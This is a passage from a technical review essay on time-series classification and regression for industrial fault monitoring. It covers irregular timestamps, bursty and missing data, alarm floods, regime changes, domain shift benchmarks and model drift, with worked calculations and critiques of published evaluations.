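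A dataset of human movement is probably more relevant to plant sensors. Five people wore tags on their ankles, chest and belt that reported their positions as they walked, sat down or fell, and the tags did not share a regular clock. ROCKET scored 0.02 on the 11 activities, about the same as always guessing one activity. LightGBM scored 0.53 on the raw readings, so the choice of final classifier does not explain ROCKET's low score. One possible reason is that merging the tags' timestamps leaves most channels empty at any given moment, so ROCKET's filters cover few complete stretches of data. A plant that merges logs from several devices could have the same problem.

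ROCKET's lead may not extend to extrinsic regression either. In a small pilot without tuning, Spinnato and Landi compared ROCKET and LightGBM with always predicting the average target. On three medical datasets, LightGBM's RMSE was 13% to 31% lower than this baseline's, while ROCKET's was 1% to 5% lower. On the garment data, neither model beat the baseline. Four datasets are too few for a ranking, but a maintenance team should not assume that the best classifier for irregular data will also be best at estimating remaining life.

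### What timestamps add

Spinnato's new method, I-BORF, modifies BORF by weighting each reading in an average by the time since the previous reading, δᵢ = tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁. This small change can change the average considerably. Suppose a sensor reports 5 bar after ten minutes without a reading, then 9 bar at each of the next three minutes. The ordinary average is 8 bar. The weighted average is (10 · 5 + 3 · 9) / 13 ≈ 5.9 bar, which is more accurate if the pressure was near 5 bar throughout the gap.

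On the benchmark's synthetic dataset, where the classes differ only in how the timestamps are spread, I-BORF scored 0.90, while BORF with the same ridge classifier scored 0.33, which is no better than guessing. The weights raised the score from 0.91 to 0.96 on the movement tags and changed it by at most 0.01 on the two medical datasets. Timestamps seem to help a lot only when the timing itself distinguishes the classes.

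I-BORF ranked first on the 15 datasets, but this does not establish that it is better than ROCKET. Spinnato used a ridge classifier with I-BORF but took ROCKET's scores from the earlier benchmark, which used LightGBM. A fair comparison would use ridge for both, which would require a way to handle missing values in ROCKET's features.

### Grid alignment and foundation models

Foundation models raise the same issue on a larger scale, because their developers usually test them on series that are already on a regular grid. *Towards Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models on Native Scientific Data*, by ODonnell, Kolbeinsson and colleagues, reports that putting data on a regular grid can cause large losses in performance, which vary with the model's architecture and don't show up in conventional benchmarks. The paper proposes a benchmark of four tasks that keeps the original timestamps. Its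 data come from nuclear fusion, healthcare and climate research, so the size of the effect on fault classification in a plant remains unknown.

*BITS* (2026) compared forecasts from three foundation models, used without further training, with forecasts from methods designed for irregular series. The foundation models generally did worse, particularly on very sparse medical and climate data. One, MIRA, remained competitive on the computing-cluster data, which have highly irregular timing but relatively few missing values. For these models, missing values may be a bigger problem than uneven timestamps.

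### When the gaps themselves change

A model that handles gaps well in testing may still fail if the pattern of gaps changes. The best evidence again concerns forecasting. *Existence Precedes Value* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Shadow, a benchmark built from 31 datasets with naturally missing values. It describes 16 of them as industrial, but these record hourly transaction volumes from an online retailer. Values are missing because of quiet hours, holidays and data pipeline failures. Only the pipeline failures have an obvious counterpart in a plant's sensor network.

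The share of missing values can change greatly over time. In one of the retail datasets, it is 0.15% in the training period, 54% in the validation period and 94% in the test period. Hu and colleagues' model, Timeflies, which predicts both future values and whether they will be recorded, did well on this dataset. But they caution that this does not show robustness to a completely new pattern of missing values, because the validation data already contained many gaps.

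They tested such a change directly by deleting random readings from five complete datasets. For a forecasting model that ignores missing values when it rescales its input, the mean absolute errors were:

| Missing in training | Missing in testing | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.543 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.562 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.612 |

Losing half of the readings raised the simpler model's error by only 3% when it had trained on data with as many gaps, but by 13% when it had trained on data with few gaps. Most of the harm came from this mismatch with the training data rather than from the lost information. The full Timeflies model did slightly better than the simpler one when the share of missing readings stayed the same, but worse under the mismatch.

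Hu and colleagues also tested regular gaps that were unrelated to the values. Timeflies learned to predict when readings would be missing (AUROC of 93%), but it forecast the values no better than a comparable model without this ability. A regular maintenance break may be just as easy to predict without revealing anything about the machine's condition.

An engineer can reduce the mismatch by deleting readings from the training data at the rates expected in use. But random deletion poorly imitates the gaps left by a sensor that cuts out when it overheats, and it leads engineers to underestimate the harm from losses that cluster in time.

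## What happens when events, readings or losses come in bursts?

A burst is a short cluster of events, readings or losses with long quiet stretches around it. The effect on a model depends on what is clustered:

| What clusters | Example | Problem for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Events | One fault sets off dozens of alarms or error messages | Most windows are empty and a few are crowded |
| Readings | A sensor reports only when its value changes | Fifty readings can cover ten minutes or a whole night |
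| Losses | A network outage removes ten readings in a row | A whole fault pattern can disappear |

Most research on bursts in sensor and monitoring data is about forecasting. For classification, the main evidence is one controlled experiment with artificial losses and some work on alarms.

### Measuring burstiness

Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*, proposed describing a sequence of events by how much the gaps between events vary and by the order in which short and long gaps occur. Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, give the usual formula for the variation. If the gaps have mean m and standard deviation s, the burstiness is

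B = (s − m) / (s + m).

Here are three sequences of ten gaps, each with a mean of 10 minutes:

| Sequence | Gaps (minutes) | s | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Ten gaps of 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Random | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 13, 20 and 35, in any order | 9.9 | about 0 |
| Bursty | Nine gaps of 1 and one of 91 | 27 | 0.46 |

B approaches 1 for extremely bursty sequences, but only if they are long. With n gaps, s can be at most m√(n − 1), so ten gaps can't give a B above 0.5. A machine with ten alarms will therefore seem less bursty than one with ten thousand, even if its alarms are just as clustered. Kim and Jo correct for this with

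A = (√(n + 1) · r − √(n − 1)) / ((√(n + 1) − 2) · r + √(n − 1)), where r = s/m.

The bursty sequence above has an A of 0.91.

Neither measure depends on the order of the gaps. Ten gaps of 1 minute followed by ten of 19 have the same B as gaps that alternate between 1 and 19, but only the first sequence contains a cluster. The memory coefficient, the correlation between each gap and the next, distinguishes them. Even together, B and the memory coefficient can miss some structure. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (Karsai and Jo, 2024) describes a Wikipedia editor with a B of 0.914 and a memory coefficient of only 0.017. The sizes of the editor's bursts still varied far more than they would if the gaps were independent.

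### Alarm floods

In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage. Guidance from IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example, and considers the flood over when the rate drops below five. According to the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), oil and gas sites average 1,200 alarms a day, or about eight every ten minutes, with peaks of 220 in ten minutes.

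Alarms cluster because one fault can trigger many of them. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of automated plant operation, describes how an abnormal condition can set off an alarm, then a protective interlock and finally a plant stop. Alarm settings can also cause bursts. If a high-pressure alarm starts and clears at 10 bar, a pressure that wavers slightly around 10 bar triggers a new alarm each time it rises past that level. If the alarm clears only below 9.5 bar, the same wavering triggers it once. A classifier that counts alarms could therefore give a different answer after an engineer changes this setting, even if the process behaves as before.

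A flood of alarms can hide the event that matters most. In 1994, a lightning strike upset the process at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, operators received an alarm at least every two or three seconds for several hours and failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel. They had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion.

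A classifier could help by recognising which known fault an alarm flood resembles. In *Advances in alarm data analysis*, Lucke, Chioua and colleagues distinguish methods that use the sequence of alarms from methods that treat alarms as time series. A sequence records that alarm A came before alarm B, while a time series also shows whether the delay was a second or five minutes.

*Convolutional kernel based classification of industrial alarm floods* applies MultiRocket, a relative of MiniRocket, to time series, and then uses an ensemble of linear classifiers. A last step estimates whether the flood belongs to any known class, so the method can answer "none of these", an option most archive datasets lack. The method did better than four existing ones on data based on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. This is some evidence that methods developed on the archives can handle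 clustered events, although floods in a real plant may be less tidy.

### Sensors that report only on change

Some sensors save power and bandwidth by sending a reading only when the value has changed by a set amount. Suppose a temperature sensor reports every change of 0.5 °C. A tank stays at 60 °C for eight hours overnight and then heats to 80 °C in ten minutes. The sensor sends nothing during the night and 40 readings during the heating. Those readings average about 70 °C, but the tank's average temperature over the period is 60.2 °C.

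A window with a fixed number of readings would cover very different lengths of time, while a window with a fixed duration could contain 40 readings or none. Repeating the last value on a regular time grid, as with the laboratory robot's log, solves both problems as long as the sensor is working. But a dead sensor also sends nothing, so the system needs an occasional "still alive" message to distinguish a dead sensor from an unchanged value.

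### Losing ten samples together or separately

Clustered losses can do much more harm than the loss rate suggests. Suppose a fault leaves a signature of 10 samples in the middle of a 100-sample window, and 10% of samples are lost. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing at least half of the signature is

Σ C(10, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 5 to 10, which is about 0.16%.

If the losses form one gap of 10 samples, the gap can start at 91 positions. In 11 of these, it covers at least half of the signature, so the chance of losing that much is 11/91, or about 12%.

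| Outcome | Independent losses | One gap of 10 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Signature complete | 35% | 79% |
| At least half lost | 0.16% | 12% |
| All lost | One in ten billion | 1.1% |

Independent losses usually remove only a sample or two from an event's signature, and a model can often estimate those from the neighbouring samples. A burst of losses leaves a longer gap, which usually misses the signature but does much more damage when it overlaps one. A robustness test that reports only "10% missing" could have used either kind of loss.

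The Gilbert–Elliott model is a simple way to generate clustered losses. *Reliability and Error Burst Length Analysis of Wireless Multi-Connectivity* (2019) uses it for a wireless link that delivers every message in its good state and none in its bad state. At each step, a good link turns bad with probability p and a bad link recovers with probability r. The long-run loss rate is p/(p + r), and the average burst lasts 1/r steps. For a 10% loss rate, r = 0.5 and p = 0.056 give bursts of two messages on average, while r = 0.1 and p = 0.011 give bursts of ten.

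Bursty losses are easy to simulate incorrectly. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) describes a network emulator with a profile meant to imitate bursty losses at the edge of a mobile cell, but earlier versions set only the first parameter, so the losses were independent.

### Clustered losses and classification accuracy

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, removed 5% to 30% of the readings from each test series in 64 UCR datasets, either at scattered points or in one block, and filled the gaps by linear interpolation. They compared a random forest that uses ten summary statistics, a nearest-neighbour classifier with dynamic time warping, and MiniRocket. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of each class that a model labels correctly, averaged across classes.

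The best of the three classifiers averaged 81.5% accuracy with scattered losses and 70.4% with blocks, so the same amount of missing data led to about 1.6 times as many errors when the losses were clustered. Accuracy was lower with blocks on 62 of the 64 datasets. MiniRocket was the best of the three in 84% of cases with scattered losses, but in 70% with blocks.

Choosing a classifier on validation data with the wrong kind of gaps lowered performance by 1.1 percentage points on average. The drop was negligible when 5% of readings were missing but reached 2.5 points at 30%. It occurred mainly on tests with scattered missing readings, because MiniRocket was chosen less often when the validation data had block-shaped gaps.

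The training data had no gaps, so the classifiers had never seen the long straight lines that interpolation produces across a block of missing readings. Training on series with similar outages might reduce the harm, as it did for the forecasting model in *Existence Precedes Value*. The losses were artificial and unrelated to the signal, whereas a real outage may have the same cause as the fault.

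In forecasting, however, scattered losses can do more harm than blocks. In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) removed readings from the history given to three foundation models, and scattered losses increased the error more for every model and at every loss rate. With half of the history missing, the error of one model, TiRex, rose by 32% with scattered losses and 17% with blocks.

The difference probably comes from how the models process the data. The paper's model, for example, divides a series into patches of 32 steps. If each reading has a 10% chance of being lost, only 3% of patches remain complete, but losing readings in one block leaves most patches complete. These models also treat missing values as unknown instead of interpolating them. A forecast can draw on cycles that repeat throughout the history, while a fault signature may occur only once. Clustered losses are therefore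 a serious risk when the label depends on one short event, but they are not always worse than scattered losses.

### Window length and rescaling

Rare bursts make it hard to choose a window length. If bursts occur at random, on average once every 1,000 samples, a 100-sample window has a 10% chance of containing one. A 95% chance requires a window of about 3,000 samples. But a burst of 10 samples is 10% of the short window and 0.3% of the long one, so it hardly changes the long window's average. MiniRocket's features have a similar weakness because they measure the fraction of the window in which a filter responds strongly. The original ROCKET also records each filter's maximum response, which doesn't shrink when the window includes more quiet samples.

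Rescaling each window to zero mean and unit standard deviation removes information about how high a lone peak was. In a window with 99 zeros and one peak of height h, the mean is 0.01h and the standard deviation is about 0.0995h. The rescaled peak is therefore (h − 0.01h) / 0.0995h ≈ 9.95, whether h was 5 or 5,000. A completely flat window has a standard deviation of zero and cannot be rescaled. In a nearly flat window, rescaling magnifies tiny fluctuations until they look like a real signal. To limit this effect, the forecasting model Toto (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, *This Time is Different*, 2025) adds a small constant when it calculates the standard deviation.

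Meyer, Sole and colleagues also apply the inverse hyperbolic sine to the rescaled values. This function leaves small values almost unchanged but turns 10, 100 and 1,000 into about 3.0, 5.3 and 7.6, so large peaks dominate less. It cannot restore a peak's original height once rescaling has removed it, but a classifier that needs the height could take each window's original mean and standard deviation as extra inputs.

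### Targets that are mostly zero

In regression, the target itself may be zero most of the time. Suppose a model estimates the scrap from each production batch. Of 100 batches, 95 have none and five have 100 kg each. If the sensor readings contain no useful information, the best the model can do is predict the same amount every time:

| Constant prediction | Root mean square error | Mean absolute error |
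|---|---|---|
| 5 kg (the mean) | 21.8 kg | 9.5 kg |
| 0 kg (the median) | 22.4 kg | 5.0 kg |

A model trained with squared error predicts the mean, which is too high for 95 batches and far too low for the other five. With absolute error it predicts zero, which is wrong for all five bad batches. Squared error also gives a few peaks great influence, since one error of 100 kg counts as much as 10,000 errors of 1 kg. One alternative is to predict whether there will be any scrap with a classifier, and how much with a separate regression model.

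Nie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Ranking*, studied this problem in forecasts of daily sales at the online retailer JD.com. They had 31,213 series of 89 days each, and trained XGBoost and a neural network, TFT, with several measures of error. The table shows how far total predictions were above or below actual sales:

| Products | XGBoost, squared error | XGBoost, absolute error | TFT, squared error | TFT, absolute error |
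|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2% | −3% | +2% | +2% |
| No sales on at least 20% of days | +12% | −39% | −8% | −53% |
| Standard deviation at least 1.5 times the mean | +26% | −69% | −33% | −89% |

Absolute error made both models predict far too little for the irregular products. Squared error made XGBoost predict too much, but TFT still predicted too little, so the choice of model matters as well. Nie and colleagues' conclusion that squared error leads to predictions that are too high therefore holds only for XGBoost in their results.

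An overall score can hide these biases. XGBoost trained with absolute error had the lowest overall error of all the combinations, yet it underestimated sales of the most variable products by 69%. Training separate XGBoost models for different kinds of product greatly reduced the differences in bias with squared error but increased them with absolute error. Overall error hardly changed in either case.

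The same error measures are common in extrinsic regression, so a model that estimates scrap or leakage could have similar biases, though their size may be quite different. Classification avoids this problem because labels have no magnitude, but a classifier can still ignore a rare class.

### Evidence from computer monitoring

BOOM, the largest public benchmark of bursty data, is also for forecasting. Cohen and colleagues released it with Toto. It contains 350 million readings in 2,807 series from the internal systems of Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computers. The series include error counts, memory use and response times. They have longer constant stretches and more extreme, lopsided peaks than the series in the general forecasting benchmark GIFT-Eval.

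Such data caused problems even in scoring. Forecasting benchmarks often divide a model's error by that of a simple forecast that repeats earlier values. On a constant series, the simple forecast has zero error, so this means dividing by zero. Cohen and colleagues had to change how they averaged the scores and evaluate the most extreme series separately.

The ranking of models also changed. These are average errors relative to the simple forecast, so lower is better:

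| Model | GIFT-Eval | BOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Toto | 0.673 | 0.617 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 0.680 | 0.725 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.725 | 0.726 |
| Moirai | 0.785 | 0.710 |

Moirai ranked last of the four models on GIFT-Eval but second on BOOM. Toto's lead was much larger on BOOM, partly because 43% of its training mixture came from Datadog's own monitoring. The training and test data came from separate computing environments, but models from other companies had not trained on Datadog's data at all.

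Training on bursty data does not seem to make a model worse on ordinary data. *Toto 2.0* (2026) reports that its model ranked first among foundation models on GIFT-Eval in May 2026, although it was trained only on monitoring data and synthetic series. Newer models have since overtaken it.

BOOM is less useful for studying faults. *TelecomTS* (2025) points out that BOOM's series are anonymous and normalised to protect privacy. A researcher therefore cannot tell whether a peak is a harmless backup or a failing server, and a classifier would need to learn that distinction.

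## What happens when the machine, the site or the operating regime changes?

A model can fail when the machine that produces its readings changes, even if every reading arrives on time. Researchers study this by dividing data into domains, which are groups with a common source or period. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes source domains from time domains. In its smartwatch example, each wearer is a source domain because wrists differ between people, and times of day are time domains because the same wearer's heart rate is lower at night. A model that relies on the time of day could raise a false alarm when the wearer works a night shift.

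In industry, another pump or another site is a new source. Changes over time differ in whether the old state returns:

| Change | Example | Does the old state return? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating regime | A furnace starts up, runs at full load, then idles | Within hours or days |
| Season | Cooling water is warmer in summer | After a year |
| Wear | A seal leaks a little more each month | Only after a repair |
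| New product or control settings | A rolling mill switches to thicker steel | Perhaps never |

An operating regime is a mode in which a process runs for a time. A month of recordings may cover all of a machine's regimes but only one season, and it cannot cover products the plant does not make yet.

### One average for several regimes

Suppose a classifier labels 97% of windows correctly in steady running and 60% in transitions between regimes. If a share p of the windows are transitions, its overall accuracy is

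0.97 · (1 − p) + 0.60 · p.

Suppose a model is 97% accurate outside transitions and 60% accurate during them. Its overall accuracy is 95.2% when transitions are 5% of the data, but 85.9% when they are 30%, as might happen if a plant switches from long production runs to small batches. The number of errors almost triples although the model hasn't changed. An engineer who knew the accuracy in each regime could have calculated this before the switch, but the overall figure of 95.2% would not have been enough to predict it.

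Most archive datasets are too small for measuring accuracy in each regime. If 5% of the 77 test windows in AutomotiveRoadTrials were transitions, there would be about four of them. An accuracy of 60% measured on four windows has a standard error of 24 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to five points would take about 100 transition windows, which at the same 5% share means about 2,000 test windows.

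Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report forecasting errors separately for each traffic regime in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* They used three foundation models to predict traffic speeds on Californian freeways. They counted a period as free flow if the speed stayed above 55 mph, as congested if it stayed below 25 mph, and as a transition otherwise. For forecasts an hour ahead in the San Francisco Bay Area, the mean absolute error was about 3 mph overall but 11 mph in transitions. In Los Angeles, it was about 6 mph overall and 10 mph in transitions.

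When a road is close to its capacity, traffic either keeps moving at around 65 mph or slows to around 15 mph. A forecast of 40 mph avoids the largest possible error but is wrong either way. The models' uncertainty ranges were also centred between the two outcomes. Ranges meant to contain the true speed 90% of the time did so in as few as 55% of transition cases.

A simple method that drew from past outcomes at the same sensor and speed gave better ranges, which contained the true speed in about 82% of transitions. But its point forecasts in transitions were no more accurate than those of the foundation models, so a sensor's history may not be enough to predict whether traffic will speed up or slow down. Wang and colleagues defined the regimes by the speeds being forecast, so an operator would know only afterwards that a forecast had been for a transition.

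Extrinsic regression can have the same problem. An estimate that a part has 50 days left may be an average of two possibilities, 10 days and 90. A classifier can show such uncertainty by giving two labels a probability of 50% each.

### Machines without a fixed sequence of regimes

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series* (Krasnikov, Meitz and colleagues, 2026) studied 334 process runs from 118 production machines in service. The machines go through many phases, which vary in order and duration. The task was anomaly detection, which is related to classification. A model learns from normal runs and then flags unusual ones.

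The test set had 46 runs, 22 of them anomalous. Isolation Forest, used here to detect unusual summary statistics, had an average F1 score of 0.12. The best method, a convolutional autoencoder, scored 0.99. This is a network that learns to reproduce normal recordings and flags those it reproduces badly.

This comparison is less informative than it looks. Flagging all 46 runs as anomalous would give an F1 score of 0.65, so a lenient enough threshold would have given Isolation Forest at least that score. For the autoencoders, Krasnikov and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on the test runs, and they describe the results as best-case performance. The training data came from the first two months of newly commissioned machines, so they exclude most wear.

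According to the paper's abstract, methods validated under simpler conditions often fail in industry. The experiments do not test this, because they include no public benchmark and do not score each phase separately. They show that a model can learn a varying process well enough to separate normal from anomalous runs, at least when labelled examples are available to set the threshold.

### When the same reading means something else

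The calculation with 97% and 60% assumes that the accuracy within each regime stays the same. It is harder to deal with a signal whose meaning depends on the regime. For a regime r, the relationship between readings and labels is

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, r) · P(r | X), summed over the regimes.

A motor current of 7 amperes is normal for the Porto compressor under load. Suppose the same current indicates a fault when the controller has told the compressor to run without load. If 95% of training windows at 7 amperes were recorded under load, a model without the regime among its inputs should always predict "healthy" at that current, and will be right 95% of the time. If new control settings reduce the share under load to 60%, the same prediction will be right 60% of the time. More training data from the old settings would not help, but adding the controller's command to the inputs would.

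The survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series*, by Wu, Teng and colleagues (2025), calls a change in P(X) alone "covariate shift" and a change in P(Y | X) "concept shift". *Which Time Series Domain Shifts can Neural Networks Adapt to?*, by Hoyez, Mirbach and colleagues, makes a similar distinction for machines in physical terms. Two identical cars driven at different speeds produce different signals, but the relationship between pedal and speed is the same, which the paper calls a content shift. Replacing the car with a truck changes that relationship, which it calls a style shift.

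A style shift can occur without any unusual sensor readings. If a valve used to respond after two seconds and now takes eight, the pressure and the valve position may each stay within their normal ranges. Checking each sensor separately would then miss the change, but a classifier that had learned the two-second delay could start to make mistakes.

### The WOODS benchmark

Gagnon-Audet and colleagues built *WOODS* to measure how well models handle unfamiliar domains. It has seven real datasets and three artificial ones. The stated goal is to find the model f with the smallest error in its worst domain, including domains absent from training:

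min over f of max over d of R_d(f),

where R_d(f) is the average error in domain d. A model that does well on nine machines and very badly on the tenth would score poorly by this standard, although its average might be good.

These are the results of standard training on the five real datasets with source domains:

| Task | Unfamiliar domain | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
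| Activity from phones and watches | Another device | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| Sleep stage from brain recordings | Another recording machine | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| Sleep stage from brain recordings | Another age group | 72.5% | 67.3% |
| Imagined movement from brain recordings | Another research group's data | 73.6% | 64.3% |
| Sign language from video | Another signer | 86.6% | 53.4% |

In the first row, the closest to industrial sensing, the error rises 2.4-fold, from 6.6% to 15.6%. Performance also drops on the two datasets with time domains. On one of them, which covers forecasting Australian electricity demand, the root mean square error is 71% higher on unfamiliar data. None of the ten datasets comes from a factory, and Gagnon-Audet and colleagues acknowledge that the collection leans towards source domains, classification and brain recordings.

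The artificial dataset Spurious-Fourier shows how a model can learn a pattern that fails in a new domain. Each signal belongs to one of two classes and contains one low-frequency and one high-frequency component. The high frequency matches the label in 75% of cases in every domain. The low frequency matches it in 80% of cases in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. A model that relies on the low frequency is therefore right 85% of the time in training but only 10% in the test, while one that relies on the high frequency is right 75% of the time in both.

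If most recordings of faulty pumps came from a hall with a humming fan, a classifier could learn to associate the hum with faults. It could then label healthy pumps as faulty in another hall with the same kind of fan.

### Do special training methods help?

Domain generalisation means training a model on several domains so that it will work in a new one without any data from it. One method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), adds a penalty unless the same final predictor is the best choice in every training domain. Another, VREx, penalises differences in error between training domains. In Spurious-Fourier, both penalties should favour the high frequency, because a rule that follows it has 25% error in both training domains, while a rule that follows the low frequency has 20% error in one and 10% in the other.

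Standard training and all eight special methods scored about 10% on this dataset. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues chose each method's settings, such as the size of its penalty, using validation data from the training domains, where the low frequency is the better predictor. Validation therefore favoured models that relied on it. When the researchers instead chose the settings using labels from the test domain, VREx reached 64% and IRM 59%, while standard training reached 12%. So the two methods could find the stable signal, but identifying the settings that found it required labels from the test domain.

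The methods designed to generalize across domains did little better than standard training on the real data. Averaged over the five datasets in the table, standard training scored 66.4% on unfamiliar domains and the best alternative scored 67.6%. IRM and VREx did worse than standard training, at 62.6% and 59.6%. On activity recognition across devices, the largest improvement was from 84.4% to 85.6%, which closes only 1.2 points of the nine-point gap.

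*ADATIME* (2022) is a benchmark of domain adaptation, in which a method also has unlabelled recordings from the new domain. It found that earlier studies often chose their models using labels from the new domain, although the methods are meant for cases where no such labels exist. It also found that realistic ways of choosing settings can work, and that with careful settings, methods developed for images were competitive with those designed for time series.

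*HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2025) compares 16 training methods on six datasets from wearable sensors. It tests models on new people, new sensor positions, other datasets and other periods. No method was always best, and standard training was the most accurate on new sensor positions. ERM++, an improved version of standard training, ranked first with a convolutional network but 14th with a transformer. Two methods designed for activity recognition ranked 12th and 15th with the convolutional network.

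Even the window length affected the results. On muscle signals from other periods, VREx scored 63% with windows of 100 readings and 76% with windows of 500, while standard training scored between 73% and 76% throughout. Testing only one length could have made VREx look either far worse than standard training or just as good.

In one respect, the tests on other periods are also easier than real use in a plant, where a model can train only on past data. Lu and colleagues divided each series into four consecutive parts and held out each part in turn, so in three of the four tests the model could train on data from after the test period.

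### Fault classification on machines

On industrial data, how much performance drops depends heavily on what changes. Goodarzi, Schütze and Schneider (2025), in *Domain shifts in industrial condition monitoring*, compared four kinds of neural network with combinations of hand-designed features and simple classifiers on seven tasks from six public datasets. With random splits, all models were almost perfect on five of the seven tasks. The researchers then held out one group at a time, such as a motor load, a level of cooling or a whole device.

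Some models remained almost perfect on two tasks. One was CWRU split by motor load. The other, classifying the condition of a valve in a hydraulic test rig, is better evidence because the CWRU split lets a model recognise the bearings. The best model classified the valve with 97% accuracy under a level of cooling it had not seen, while the best accuracy for the condition of the same rig's pressure accumulator was 85%.

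Accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing in the task with new devices, whereas the remaining hydraulic evidence alone might suggest a modest loss. In this task, an electromechanical axis moves back and forth until it wears out, and the model has to tell from a microphone recording which of five stages of wear the axis has reached. There were only four devices, so the result is weak evidence of how large the loss would be elsewhere. A new axis may sound different when healthy, or it may wear in a different way. Calibrating the model on the new axis while it is healthy could correct for the difference in healthy sound, but not for the difference in wear.

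The valve model may also help explain why some models carry over. Only the first pressure drop in each cycle depends on the valve, and the best feature-based model used four features that pointed to this part of the signal. Choosing such a model in advance is harder. Goodarzi and colleagues tried 70 combinations of features and classifiers and reported the best one for each task. On the hydraulic tasks, the best and worst combinations differed by about 60 percentage points.

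### A regression model in a new oil field

Domain generalisation had better results in a study of drilling. Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, predicted stick-slip, a vibration in which the drill bit repeatedly stops and then spins much faster than the pipe at the surface. The target is

SSI = (fastest bit speed − slowest bit speed) / average bit speed.

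If the bit averages 120 revolutions per minute but varies between 0 and 240, the index is 2. The model had to estimate this index from 60 seconds of surface measurements, such as torque and the weight on the bit. The researchers trained and validated the model on six wells and tested it on three wells from two other fields.

Their best method trains two networks against each other. One predicts the index from a set of learned features, and the other tries to tell from the same features which well the data came from. The training objective is

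prediction error − λ · (error in identifying the well),

so the features improve when they help to predict vibration and when they make the wells harder to tell apart. This method performed 10% better than the ordinary network, and IRM performed 8% better. The difference was much larger for severe vibration, where detection rose from 20% to 60% of events.

IRM did worse than standard training in *WOODS*, so how well these methods work may depend on the problem. In drilling, the physical link between surface torque and vibration is probably similar from well to well, so the network has a stable relationship to learn. The comparison may also slightly favour the new methods, because Yahia and colleagues tuned the network's depth and regularisation with the adversarial method and then kept those settings.

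They had the same validation problem as Gagnon-Audet and colleagues. Validation error was low when the validation wells resembled most of the training wells, and higher when they did not. A company could therefore make its model look ready for a new field by validating it on wells similar to those it was trained on.

### Gradual and sudden change

A new well is different from the start. On a machine already in service, the data may change slowly or all at once. Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments*, compared both cases for early classification, in which a model receives a series bit by bit and must decide when it has seen enough to answer. A fault detector that can stop a batch before it is ruined has a similar task. The cost of each answer is

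0.8 · (1 if wrong, 0 if right) + 0.2 · (share of the series used).

A correct answer halfway through costs 0.1 and a wrong one costs 0.9. The data were artificial series of 100 readings, each with a pattern shaped like a digit. The researchers changed the data over 100 steps and updated the models with new labelled series. They compared systems that use separate models for the label and the timing with systems that learn both together, including their own, DQeND. The table shows total costs, so lower is better:

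| Change | Separate, timing model fixed | Separate, both updated | DQeND | ELECTS (also joint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern moves later gradually | 29.0 | 31.9 | 16.2 | 17.3 |
| Noise grows gradually | 46.1 | 37.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| Pattern moves later suddenly | 31.1 | 23.3 | 18.9 | 30.0 |
| Classes are regrouped suddenly | 32.2 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

Joint learning helped most when the pattern moved gradually, because the model had to learn both to wait longer and to recognise the pattern in a new place. Part of its advantage under sudden changes may come from the retraining schedule, since in those tests the separate systems were retrained only at fixed intervals while the joint ones kept learning.

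The last row shows a change in P(Y | X). The series look the same, but digits that belonged to one class now belong to the other. This would happen in a factory if a new quality standard reclassified some acceptable scratches as defects. With this kind of change, DQeND did no better than the separate systems, and after repeated changes it increasingly answered too early.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, measured how fast models decline without updates, using images and text instead of sensor data. They trained each model on all data up to a given period, then tested it on every period. Decay is the average score on the last period in the training data minus the average score on later periods. One task was to tell male from female students in American yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The accuracy of a convolutional network fell from 93% to 79%, and that of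 a simple network with no built-in assumptions about image structure fell from 69% to 62%.

The convolutional network lost twice as many percentage points as the simple network, and its degradation was 2.9 compared with 1.2. It was still more accurate on average, although its lead shrank over longer gaps. A model that was poor from the beginning can therefore have low degradation, so degradation should be reported together with the error itself.

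Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the convolutional network relied on fine details that go out of date quickly, such as hairstyles. When the task was sorting scientific papers by subject, no type of network had much of an advantage at first, and nearly all of them declined by similar amounts. It is unknown whether vibration or pressure data follow either pattern.

### Retraining and the labels it needs

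The usual reply to all these results is that a plant can update its model. What that requires depends on the method, as this table shows. The first four rows follow the comparison by Lu and colleagues:

| Approach | Data needed from the new machine or period |
|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | None |
| Domain adaptation | Recordings before use, usually unlabelled |
| Source-free adaptation | The same, but the original training data are no longer needed |
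| Test-time adaptation | Unlabelled recordings as they arrive |
| Fine-tuning or retraining | Labelled recordings |

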